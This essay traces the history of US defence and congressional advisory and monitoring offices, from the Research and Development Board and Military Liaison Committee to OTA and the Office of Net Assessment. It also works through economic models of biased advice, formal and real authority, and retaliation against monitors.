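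The panels compared the services' projects, looked for gaps and duplication, and sent recommendations up to the committees and the Board. A service that disliked a recommendation could object through its representatives at every level. Agreement was hard to reach on missiles, for example. In 1946 Major General Henry Aurand, the research director of the Army's General Staff, had argued that missiles were basically rockets and that airmen, whose business was pilots, had a doubtful claim to them. Air leaders believed that their service's long-range future lay in missiles. A panel could establish that two projects overlapped, but its officers had little reason to vote their own service out of missile development.

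The U.S. Congress tried to strengthen the chairman in 1949 by amending the Act. The amendments let the President appoint him, with the Senate's consent, to the National Security Council, the government's senior committee on defence and foreign policy. They also let him decide matters before the Board, but only on subjects that the Secretary of Defense had authorised, and subject to the Secretary's authority. In practice, a chairman who wanted to stop a service's favourite project still needed the Secretary's backing. He also relied on the services to tell him about their projects, which gave him a reason not to overrule them often.

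President Dwight Eisenhower abolished the Board in 1953, on the advice of a committee under Nelson Rockefeller that included Bush. Eisenhower argued that such boards were too slow and clumsy to help the Secretary manage the department. The Board struggled partly because its members kept their jobs in the services, so they had to judge programmes that their own superiors were promoting. The Board's duties passed to the Secretary, who divided them between an assistant secretary for research and development and another for applications engineering.

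The Board therefore does not fit the rule neatly. Its chairman had gained authority four years before the Board was abolished, and the assistant secretaries who continued its work had no service representatives to outvote them. But they still could not direct the services' laboratories. According to the preface of a Department of Defense collection of the founding documents, Congress and the executive intended the changes of 1949, 1953 and 1958 to unify the armed forces through more centralised direction. The 1953 reform was a step towards this because it made the coordinators answer to one superior, though the power to command came only later.

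### The duty to inform in atomic energy

The U.S. Congress handled atomic weapons differently, by taking them away from the Army. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the bomb factories and laboratories to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members. The Army and Navy, which would have to use the bombs, appointed the members of a Military Liaison Committee.

The Commission had to "advise and consult" with this committee on the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs, and keep it fully informed. The duty covered all matters that the committee itself considered to have a military application, so the Commission could not avoid the duty by classifying an awkward subject as civilian. However, the committee had to know that a subject existed before it could make that judgment.

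If the committee thought that something the Commission did, proposed to do or failed to do would harm the services' responsibilities, it could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. If either Secretary agreed, he could refer the matter to the President, whose decision was final. The officers on the committee therefore needed a Cabinet member's support to reach the President, which probably discouraged minor complaints.

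The largest early dispute was over custody of the finished bombs. The services wanted to hold them so that crews could train with them and have them ready in an emergency. In July 1948 James Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, took the request to President Harry Truman, and the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee helped present it. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Commission, argued for civilian custody, and Truman agreed with him. The services gained custody only gradually, from 1950 onwards.

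Congress set a stronger reporting duty for its own benefit, requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of members of both houses, "fully and currently informed" of its activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, this committee had exclusive jurisdiction over atomic energy bills and was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with legislative authority. Because it could draft the laws under which the Commission worked, it was not strictly a monitoring staff. The Military Liaison Committee had a similar claim to information but far weaker means of enforcing it.

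The Joint Committee gathered evidence from more than one source. When it investigated the Atomic Energy Commission in 1949, the Committee's chairman put correspondence about the Eniwetok weapons tests into the record. The correspondence, listed in a Commission paper, concerned how well the Commission and the armed forces had cooperated in planning and conducting the tests. However, only the Commission was required by law to inform the Committee until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 extended that duty to the Department of Defense.

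Even the stronger duty could fail. In June 1956 the Commission's advisers on reactor safety reported on a reactor that a group of companies wanted to build on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. The design was a fast breeder, which is meant to produce more fuel than it consumes. The advisers doubted that anyone yet had enough information to be sure it could operate safely. Members of Congress heard about the report when one of the commissioners, Thomas Murray, mentioned it in testimony. The Commission then offered the report to the Joint Committee only on condition that it be kept confidential, and the committee refused. In August the Commission issued the construction permit anyway.

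The Commission was obliged to keep the committee "currently" informed, but it had still chosen when to disclose the report and on what terms. The committee sought a change in the law, and in 1957 Congress gave the safety advisers a permanent statutory basis, required them to review applications for power reactors and made their reports public. The Commission then needed a published report from its sceptical advisers before it could license a power reactor, although it could still disagree with them.

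### Keller and the missile programme

When the Korean War began in 1950, the Army, Navy and Air Force had many missile projects but few missiles that troops could use. George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, appointed K. T. Keller of the Chrysler car company as the first Director of Guided Missiles. The services kept their own programmes, and Keller's task was to advise the Secretary on how to direct and coordinate them. He had a small staff, and his deputy was Kenneth Nichols, an Army general who had also served on the Military Liaison Committee.

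Keller had much more influence than this remit suggests. Time's *Missiles Away* describes him as a production man with little patience for visionary plans, who wanted missiles built and flying. It credits his drive for four missiles that entered service: the Air Force's Matador, the Army's Nike and Corporal, and the Navy's Terrier. He had the President's support, and the war had made more money available. He also wanted to build missiles that the services had already designed, so the people who had to carry out his recommendations welcomed many of them.

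Critics complained that Keller had filled the inventory with mediocre weapons that soon needed replacing. Time answered that his programme had created the factories, test ranges and experience on which later missiles depended. Both points may be right, and they suggest a limit to his kind of influence. He could speed up what the services were willing to make, but he had less success in deciding which service should give up a project, and the rivalry over long-range missiles continued after he left.

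Charles Wilson, who became Secretary of Defense in 1953, abolished the office that year and returned its work to the service secretaries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* describes more than a decade of fumbling by directors, committees and special assistants, most of it under Wilson. It blames the fumbling on his background as president of General Motors, which it claims made him impatient with any development that was not heading for production. The magazine belongs to an association that promotes the Air Force, so its criticism of the Pentagon's coordinators is not surprising.

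Air & Space Forces Magazine contrasts the coordinators with General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme from 1954. According to the magazine, he had almost absolute authority over the programme for its first five years and answered for the result. He worked outside the normal channels, reported directly to the Secretary of the Air Force and could take urgent problems to the Secretary of Defense. His success is good evidence that a difficult weapon benefits from a single commander. It is weaker evidence against coordinators, because his missiles also had the highest national priority and the money that came with it. His command covered only one service's missiles and did not settle how many kinds of missile the country needed.

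The department restored the post within about four years of Wilson abolishing it. By 1957 Wilson had a special assistant for guided missiles, William Holaday, a former research director at an oil company. In November of that year, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellite, Holaday received Keller's old title. Time reported that his new orders gave him more authority than before.

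### The Director of Defense Research and Engineering

Eisenhower wanted a more general solution. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises a 1958 meeting in which he complained to legislative leaders that he often had to settle disputes the Defense Department should have settled. He wanted Congress to appropriate all military money to the Secretary of Defense and to let the Secretary control appointments and promotions. Congress would not go that far and continued to give each service its own appropriations.

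The U.S. Congress did agree to a Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Its *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1958* (1958) abolished the post of assistant secretary for research and engineering and made the new Director the Secretary's principal adviser on scientific and technical matters. The Director also supervised all research and engineering in the department. Where the Secretary thought particular work needed central management, the Director could direct and control it, including by moving it from one service to another.

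LeMay's regulation had also contained the words "direct and supervise", but another regulation could undercut it, and the head of the command he had to supervise reported to the same superior as he did. The Director's authority came from a statute, and he ranked above the assistant secretaries and acted for a Secretary whom all three services had to obey. In June 1959 the first Director, the physicist Herbert York, tried to cancel Saturn, a large rocket that an Army team was developing. No chairman of the Research and Development Board had been in a position to attempt this. York did not get his way entirely, because the rocket's supporters won a review and the project moved to the civilian space agency, NASA.

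By this stage the Director was more than a monitor, because he shared responsibility for the programmes he supervised and had his own decisions to defend. Congress later created separate Pentagon staff offices to report on programmes they did not manage.

### Survival without command

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) kept the Military Liaison Committee, which lasted until 1986 without gaining the power to order anyone to build or store a bomb. It is an exception to the rule that a coordinating office must gain authority or disappear. Both sides needed the committee because the Commission had to know what weapons the services required, and the services could not get atomic weapons from anyone else. As with the Navy's General Board, a regular place in other people's work seems to have protected the committee better than command authority would have.

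The Scientific Advisory Board survived because commands had little to gain by fighting it. It had no laboratories, ran no programmes and could not compel the Chief of Staff to read its reports. It outlived LeMay's office and was still advising the Air Force in the 1960s. In 1949 its committee under Ridenour persuaded Vandenberg to take research away from Air Materiel Command, which LeMay's office had not managed to do. The board had been giving similar advice since 1945, but it succeeded only when a Chief of Staff asked for its opinion and was prepared to act on it.

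Authority did not guarantee survival either. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was among the most powerful committees Congress had ever created, but it was abolished in 1977, after critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear programme. The rule is also hard to disprove without a time limit, since governments eventually reorganise almost every office they create. Air Research and Development Command had the laboratories, staff and contracts that LeMay had lacked. The Air Force renamed it Air Force Systems Command in 1961 and merged it with the logistics command in 1992, which put development and supply under one headquarters again.

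## Research on advice without authority, 1950 to 1997

While the Pentagon was reorganising its research offices, an American sociologist was studying similar friction in factories. Economists later built mathematical models of how much a leader can learn from an adviser with different aims. None of this work concerned military monitoring staffs, so applying it to them is an inference. But it helps explain why commands withheld information from advisers, and how an office that commands nobody can still get the decisions it wants.

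### Dalton's three plants

In a factory, the line consists of the foremen and superintendents who run production. The staff are specialists, such as chemists, accountants and industrial engineers, who study the work and recommend changes. In *Conflicts between Staff and Line Managerial Officers* (1950), Melville Dalton doubted that specialists would be content without authority over production, or that line managers would welcome their suggestions. Companies had assumed both when they hired many specialists over the previous few decades.

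He gathered his material in three plants in related industries, which employed between 4,500 and 20,000 people. In some of the management groups he had been a member himself, and in others he relied on informants he knew well. One of the larger plants gave him complete figures on age and education:

| Group | Mean age | Mean years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Staff heads, specialists and their assistants | 42.9 | 14.6 |
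| Other salaried staff | 31.0 | 13.1 |
| Line superintendents | 48.7 | 13.1 |
| General foremen | 50.0 | 11.2 |
| First-line foremen | 48.5 | 10.5 |

A typical junior specialist was more than 17 years younger than the foreman whose work he was trying to change, and had over two more years of education. In one plant, turnover in the staff between 1944 and 1950 was two to four times as high as in the line.

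Dalton named three main causes of the conflict. Staff officers were ambitious and wanted personal recognition, but their departments had few levels and so offered few promotions. They also had to justify their existence by getting the line to accept new methods. And they needed the approval of senior line managers to reach the higher staff posts. Differences in dress, manners and education made the conflict worse, and older managers disliked taking what felt like instruction from much younger men.

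The line had practical reasons to resist too. A foreman who adopted a better method might look foolish for not having thought of it. The change could also disrupt working arrangements he depended on or expose forbidden practices. Some staff agreed to postpone a new method in return for line officers' cooperation later. A leader who saw only the cooperation would not have known that the staff had delayed a new method to get it.

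One of Dalton's plants, which he called Milo, had something close to a monitoring staff. Dalton wrote that its auditing department answered directly to the corporation's central office and included units that checked inventory and costs. Other specialists at Milo unofficially helped senior line executives learn of irregularities in production. Dalton's *Managing the Managers* (1955) describes what happened when a central office imposed a new control on the managers of one unit. Informal groups of managers worked to evade or modify the directives until the two sides reached a practical compromise. Even with line authority over the unit, the central office could not be sure that the managers would comply.

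Dalton's study of three plants can show that such conflict occurs and how it works from day to day, but not how common it is. The plants were in related industries, he chose them because he had access, and nobody can repeat his observations. His figures also cannot separate the causes he named, because the people without authority were also younger, better educated and more likely to leave. When he wrote, graduates were joining companies run largely by men who had risen from the shop floor, which may have made the contrast between the two groups unusually sharp.

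According to *Line & HR Conflict* (2012), a 1969 study by Belasco and Alutto concluded that such conflict might be less severe than earlier writers had assumed, and different in kind. The two groups disagreed only moderately, and only about how much more say in decisions people should have in future. Pondy's *Organizational Conflict* (1967) explained the conflict as bargaining over scarce resources, which does not depend on age or manners. *Professional Pluralism in an Industrial Organization* also emphasises claims to limited resources, and argues that specialists need an executive with formal authority over them to protect them. The Air Force's researchers had no such protector when the comptroller took positions from them.

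Dalton's staff officers had an incentive to find faults in the line's work because they needed to justify their existence, but they also had an incentive to overlook faults because they hoped for promotion.

### How much a biased adviser can communicate

Three decades later, the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much information advice can convey when the adviser and the leader want different things. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

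In the standard example, a new technology's readiness for use is *x*, a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows *x*. The leader chooses a pace of adoption *y* and wants it to match *x*, so her loss is (*y* − *x*)². The adviser wants a slightly faster pace than the facts justify, so his loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias. Both of them know *b*.

If the leader believed an adviser who announced *x*, the adviser would do better by announcing *x* + *b*. The leader knows this and discounts the figure, which gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate further, so precise advice cannot be credible. A vague message can be credible because the adviser must then jump at least to the next interval to exaggerate, and this may take the leader further than even the adviser wants.

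To find the intervals, call their boundaries *a*₀ = 0, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to *a*ₙ = 1, where *N* is the number of intervals. A leader who hears that *x* lies in a particular interval chooses its midpoint. When *x* falls exactly on a boundary *aᵢ*, the adviser must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so his preferred pace, *aᵢ* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

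*aᵢ* + *b* = ½ [ (*aᵢ*₋₁ + *aᵢ*)/2 + (*aᵢ* + *aᵢ*₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

*aᵢ*₊₁ − *aᵢ* = (*aᵢ* − *aᵢ*₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the first has length *L*, the lengths are *L*, *L* + 4*b*, *L* + 8*b* and so on. Together they must cover the whole scale, so *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *L* has to be greater than zero, *N* messages are possible only if

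2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side of the condition is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser has at most three credible messages. The first interval runs from 0 to 0.133, the second to 0.467 and the third to 1. Within an interval of length *L*, the leader's average squared error is *L*²/12, and *x* falls in that interval with probability *L*, so her expected squared error is the sum of *L*³/12 over the intervals. This comes to about 0.016, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, if she hears nothing. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages fail the condition, so nothing the adviser says is credible.

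The unequal intervals mean that an adviser who favours adoption can be fairly precise about bad news, because it goes against his interest, but is vague about good news. A leader therefore learns much more from a developer's report that a system is not ready than from a report that it is.

The model also allows less communication than this maximum. An adviser and leader with a bias of 0.05 could use only two messages, for an expected error of about 0.023, or the leader could ignore the adviser. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel showed that before the adviser learns the facts, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most messages. If they use it, the leader does better as their preferences become more alike.

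The example also provides an argument for giving advisers authority. If the leader let the adviser decide, he would always choose *x* + *b*, so her squared error would be *b*².

| Adviser's bias | Most credible messages | Leader's expected error with advice | Her error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
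| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |

In every row, the leader would do better to hand over the decision. She does better by deciding with no information only when the bias exceeds about 0.29. So a leader who is confident that a developer's aims are close to her own may reasonably leave the decision to the developer. The case for keeping it is strongest when their aims are far apart.

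But the example assumes that the adviser already knows the facts. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert first chooses what to learn, and some information is more useful to him than to the decision-maker. An expert with the power to decide learns what he needs for his own preferred action, but one who can only advise knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on such information, so in some problems he gathers information that is equally useful to both. In those problems, the decision-maker does better by taking advice than by delegating. This is a good argument for keeping a monitoring staff advisory, since much of its job is choosing what to investigate.

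### From developer to staff to leader

Information about a technology usually passes from the developer to the monitoring staff and then to the leader. The same model can describe both steps.

Suppose the developer has a bias of 0.2 and the staff shares the leader's aims exactly. If the staff can only ask questions, the developer has two credible messages, covering 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1. An honest staff can pass these on but cannot make them more precise, so the leader's expected error is 0.061, the same as if she had asked the developer herself. In this model, an honest intermediary without an access right may save her time but adds no information.

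If the staff has a bias of 0.05 but its access right lets it observe *x* directly, the developer's messages no longer matter. The leader can distinguish three messages from the staff, and her expected error falls to 0.016. She gains more from a somewhat biased staff that observes *x* directly than from an unbiased one that depends on the developer's account. The Navy's Coordinator of Research and Development, for example, depended largely on what the bureaus chose to tell him.

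A staff that depends on the developer can also damage the information it receives, but only if its bias is fairly large. Suppose the developer has a bias of 0.05 and its three messages lead the leader to choose 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A staff that hears the lowest message and wants to exaggerate has to move the leader's choice from 0.067 to 0.3. It gains from this only if its own bias is more than about 0.117, half the gap between those two choices. A staff with a smaller bias repeats the message faithfully. If the bias is larger, the leader can no longer trust the staff's reports as stated, and the three-message arrangement stops working.

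In real offices, a leader seldom knows exactly how biased her monitors are. She may not even know whether they overstate risks to prove their worth or understate them to stay on good terms with the people they watch. If she guesses wrong, she will correct their reports in the wrong direction.

### Formal and real authority

A leader with poor information may have the right to decide but little influence over the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate consider several possible projects. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so neither would pick at random.

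Both try to learn what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then chooses the project she likes best. If she fails but the subordinate succeeds, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, he proposes his own favourite. She approves it, since it is probably acceptable to her and any other choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior could legally overrule him. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

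For example, suppose *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.6. The superior makes an informed choice in 20 per cent of cases, the subordinate gets his way in 48 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 32 per cent. The subordinate therefore decides more than twice as often as the superior, who has the right to decide. King William approved every order Moltke drafted, so Moltke had real authority without formal authority. LeMay's research office was in nearly the opposite position, with formal authority over laboratories that it did not control in practice.

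Acquisition Talk's *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (2019) quotes a similar argument. When an executive follows staff advice, he holds the legal authority but the staff has made the judgement. A staff has trouble justifying its existence if nobody ever accepts its advice, but if the executive always accepts it, the staff is in effect making the decisions. The line therefore has a reason to resent a staff even when the staff has carefully avoided giving orders.

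A monitoring staff can increase the leader's real authority by informing her, which raises *E* and lets her overrule a developer whose proposals she would otherwise have approved. The staff can also acquire real authority itself if she cannot check its findings any better than she could check the developer's.

Aghion and Tirole identified several conditions that give a subordinate more real authority. One is overload, because a superior with many subordinates has less time to study each proposal. Another is urgency, because a superior who can't easily wait investigates only briefly before approving a project. Company directors who first see an annual report when the documents arrive, for example, usually have to accept it. A subordinate with several superiors may be able to play them off against each other, but may also face a veto from any of them.

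All this suggests that a monitor should report early. In one version of the model, the subordinate may start a project without approval, and the superior can stop it later but loses something by doing so. She intervenes only if the project is bad enough to outweigh that loss. A monitor who reports after work has begun must therefore find a larger problem to change the superior's mind than one who reports before.

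In this model, more oversight also weakens the subordinate's incentive to learn about projects. He makes the effort because he hopes to get his favourite approved, and he has less reason to try if the superior is likely to overrule him. If the burden of effort rises with its square, raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example above lowers *e* from 0.6 to 0.375. The chance that neither learns anything falls only from 32 to 31 per cent. The superior still gains because she now chooses for herself in half the cases, but she has partly replaced the subordinate's knowledge with her own.

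Whether monitoring discourages a subordinate's initiative depends on what the monitor is looking for. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes the subordinate behave better. A staff that checks whether a developer ran a promised safety test is doing ordinary monitoring. But if the staff helps decide which line of research to pursue, it risks discouraging the developer's own search.

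Subordinates may also withhold information that would help a superior investigate. A better-informed superior is more likely to choose a project that suits her, from which the subordinate can expect only a share, β, of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. In the model, he helps her only if β is greater than *e*, his chance of learning enough to propose a project himself. If *e* is 0.6, for example, he shares what he knows when β is 0.7 but not when it is 0.4. If he had the right to decide, he would lose nothing by telling her, because she could only make suggestions.

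On this account, people may not be candid even with a monitor who lacks command authority, because they also have to consider what the leader who receives the report can do to them. The Navy's bureaus had little to fear from the Coordinator himself, but he worked for a Secretary who could reorganise them.

### Verification, reputation and retaliation

These models are useful because they leave things out, but some of what they omit matters a great deal to monitors. The basic cheap-talk model has no verification, reputation or retaliation. Aghion and Tirole included some verification and discussed reputation, but did not deal with retaliation as such.

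Verification can change the results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from an approach that Grossman and Milgrom each began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose a developer can prove how ready his system is, and the leader knows that he has the proof. A developer with an excellent system will show it. The leader then concludes that a silent developer has a less than excellent system, so the next best developer also shows his proof, and so on until the leader assumes that any silent developer has the worst system. The argument fails if the leader does not know that the proof exists, because she then cannot infer anything from silence. Requiring developers to register tests before running them would therefore help, even if the results stayed private at first.

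Partial verification also helps. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added messages that are costly to falsify, and found that the results approach those of pure cheap talk as that cost shrinks. In the worked example, a developer could gain at most *b*² by lying if the leader believed him, so an expected penalty above that amount would keep him honest. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the punishment, so a staff that inspects a tenth of the developer's claims needs a punishment more than ten times that gain. Doubling the developer's bias quadruples the required penalty.

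A leader can also use her formal authority to obtain evidence. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one of the plausible projects would harm the leader. Even if she knows nothing, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. A required report can work the same way if its author can check the proof and the leader is prepared to withhold approval.

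Reputation can make honest advice more attractive when an adviser and a leader expect to deal with each other again. A leader who can compare earlier forecasts with later events will learn which advisers to trust, and an adviser may give up a small gain now to be believed later on something more important. However, feedback on a new technology may take years, and a warning that prevents an accident can look like a false alarm. Reputation can also distort advice, because a monitor known for pessimism may hold back an accurate warning to appear balanced. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior may also benefit from a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, which preserves their initiative on the rest.

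Retaliation works differently from bias, because it attaches a cost to the message itself. Consider a staff that sees *x*, here the size of a danger, and wants exactly what the leader wants. It has two reports, "low" and "high", and without retaliation it would switch from one to the other at 0.5. Now suppose that the monitored command punishes every "high" report, by cutting off contacts or blocking promotions, at a cost *r* to the staff. At the new switching point *a*, the staff's loss from a "low" report must equal its loss from a "high" one plus *r*:

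(*a*/2)² = ((1 − *a*)/2)² + *r*, which gives *a* = ½ + 2*r*

If *r* is 0.05, the staff reports "low" for every danger up to 0.6. If *r* is 0.25, it never reports "high", although it has no bias. A leader who knows about the punishment can treat a "low" report with suspicion, but she cannot recover the warnings that the staff did not give.

Dalton's staff officers faced a loss of this kind because they needed line managers' approval for promotion. A later field experiment in India tested the effect of making auditors financially independent of the firms they inspected. An office can reduce *r* by protecting its members' jobs and giving them access that the monitored command cannot withdraw. A legal duty to report on a fixed date may also help, since a legally required report is harder to treat as a hostile act.

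## Offices with only the power to report, 1972 to 2026

Between 1972 and 1983, the United States created three offices that mainly produced reports. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote for Congress, the Office of Net Assessment wrote for the Secretary of Defense, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation wrote for both. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. In March 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth abolished the Office of Net Assessment, and in May he cut the testing office's civilian posts by two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on the count.

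### The Office of Technology Assessment

*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* traces the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to disputes over a supersonic airliner and anti-ballistic missiles, and to tension between Congress and the executive branch. Congress had to vote on money for such projects, but many of the experts worked for the agencies and companies that wanted to build them. In October 1972, President Richard Nixon signed the act creating OTA. According to OTA's last annual report, the office's governing board first met in April 1973 and the office began work in January 1974.

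Six senators and six representatives sat on the Board, with equal numbers from each party. The Board appointed the director and could issue subpoenas by majority vote, so neither party could use that power alone. Committee chairs usually requested the studies and the Board approved them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. A small team then hired contractors, held workshops and consulted a panel of outside experts and interested parties. Outside reviewers checked the draft. A full study often took at least 18 months.

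The finished study set out several policy options but recommended none. OTA delivered it to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* contrasts this with the Congressional Research Service, which can answer one member without telling the others. OTA therefore had hundreds of clients in Congress, but no committee had to wait for its report before voting.

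OTA had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million in its last full year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). The office produced around 50 publications a year. Dividing its whole budget, which also covered testimony to committees, by that number gives about $440,000 per publication.

### The missile-defence studies

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop it. OTA asked the physicist Ashton Carter to assess the space weapons that such a defence might use. In a paper published in April 1984, Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be the basis for public expectations or national policy. Pentagon officials disputed his technical claims and asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent it to outside experts, who supported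 its main conclusion, and OTA refused to withdraw it.

A larger OTA study, published in 1988, examined the software that would have to track thousands of objects and assign weapons to them within minutes. Nobody could test this software in a real nuclear attack, and OTA found a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time anyone needed it. Because the study used secret material, the Pentagon had to review the text. The public version appeared months after the classified one, with some chapters missing. The review let the Pentagon decide what the public read, whereas in 1984 it could only protest about a paper that was already public.

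Congress gave the programme less money than Reagan requested. It is hard to tell how much OTA's studies contributed to this, because many scientists outside OTA had similar doubts. Some conservatives took the studies as evidence of bias, which probably reduced support for OTA. That cannot explain the office's closure by itself, because Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987 and continued to fund it.

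### OTA's closure and the GAO team

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and OTA was part of Congress's own budget. Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for that budget, announced that he intended to end OTA's funding. He complained that OTA produced information that was already public and that other agencies could collect (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican member of OTA's Board, replied that no other agency could take on the work. Charles Bowsher headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which was also losing staff and money. He called transferring the work "not too feasible". Critics also often said that OTA's studies took longer than many of the debates they were meant to inform.

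The House voted to keep a smaller version of OTA, but the final bill provided money only to close it. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, attributes OTA's weak position partly to its neutrality. Because OTA had presented itself as an objective source of information, it had difficulty explaining why the much larger Congressional Research Service could not do the same job. In the 1970s critics had accused OTA of serving Senator Edward Kennedy, the Board's first chairman, and under Gibbons it took great care to avoid appearing partisan.

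The format of OTA's reports also made its influence hard to demonstrate. The Scientist judged that the reports only occasionally had a clear effect on Congress. A committee could present an option it chose from a report as its own, and it might leave no record when a report showed it that a proposal was unworkable.

Congress never repealed the law that established OTA, so it could restart the office by funding it and appointing a Board. In 2019 the House approved a $6 million appropriation to do this, but it did not become law. Congress had instead been building a similar capability inside GAO since 2002, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) recounts. GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019.

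The GAO team benefits from its parent agency, which has a legal right to examine federal records and a head who serves a 15-year term. Unlike OTA, it has no board of legislators with a personal interest in its studies. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), a Harvard paper, considered giving the GAO team more money and autonomy or reviving OTA with updated procedures. It favoured doing both, with each office specialising. This would cost more, but Congress could then compare two accounts of the same technology.

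### How net assessment worked

CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) describes the Office of Net Assessment as having about a dozen people and a research budget of roughly $20 million. The office began in 1973 through an agreement between Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, and James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, served until January 2015 under twelve Secretaries of Defense, one of them twice. He sent his findings directly to senior leaders so that other parts of the Pentagon could not block or dilute them.

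A net assessment compares the United States with a rival over time. The analysts first choose a competition, such as the balance between NATO and Soviet-led forces in Central Europe. They collect evidence on both sides' weapons, training, supplies and plans, and try to learn how the rival measures its own strength. Then they compare trends and look for differences that one side could exploit. They diagnose problems and opportunities, usually without recommending the purchase of a particular weapon.

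Marshall observed in the 1970s that the Soviet Union spent heavily on defending a very long frontier against aircraft. A count of bombers and interceptors would show how many aircraft might get through, but Marshall also asked what else the Soviet Union could have bought with the money. American bombers might be worth keeping partly because they led Soviet leaders to spend on purely defensive radars and interceptors.

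Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense from 1981 to 1987, made this approach policy. In his annual report of February 1986, he made "competitive strategies" a main theme for the rest of his time in office, and he later set up a council of senior officials to apply it. The decision can be traced to Marshall's office, which developed the approach, but the effect on forces is less clear. The services still chose most of their own weapons, and the initiative faded after Weinberger left.

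Other Secretaries treated the office differently. In 1997 William Cohen planned to move it out of the Pentagon to the National Defense University, until Marshall's supporters objected. Donald Rumsfeld asked Marshall in 2001 to lead a review of defence strategy. Ashton Carter, the author of OTA's 1984 paper, was Secretary when James Baker succeeded Marshall in 2015. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, Carter wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the office's usual studies of the next 20 to 30 years.

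The office's record is hard to judge because much of it is secret. The New York Times (2025) quotes the political scientist Eliot Cohen as saying that some studies "went to only one or two consumers". CNAS credits the office with recognising in the 1990s that China intended to challenge the United States, when many in Washington expected it to become a cooperative partner. This was an impressive forecast, but outsiders cannot compare it with the office's failed forecasts.

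### The order of March 2025 and the office's present status

Hegseth's memo of 13 March 2025 reassigned the civilian staff, returned military officers to their services and ended the office's contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office to suit Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon publicly explained that the change would focus resources on the most pressing security challenges.

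Senator Chuck Grassley had been criticising the office's spending, and in February he had asked Hegseth for information about its net assessments since 2007 and a decade of its contracts. Fox News reported that he welcomed the order as a saving of more than $20 million a year. RSIS (2025) argues that politics was at least part of the motive. It cites a Pentagon social media post from the next day that linked the office to the "Russian collusion hoax", the post's term for the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The timing and the post support this view, but it was also reasonable for Grassley to ask whether an office with so few readers was producing net assessments.

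Later accounts of the office's status seem to conflict. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* describes it as restored with a smaller budget, citing a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". But in a list of key officials up to July 2026, the Department of Defense (2026) places the director among former and disestablished positions. The department states that Hegseth abolished both the office and the post "by administrative action" and does not mention a restoration.

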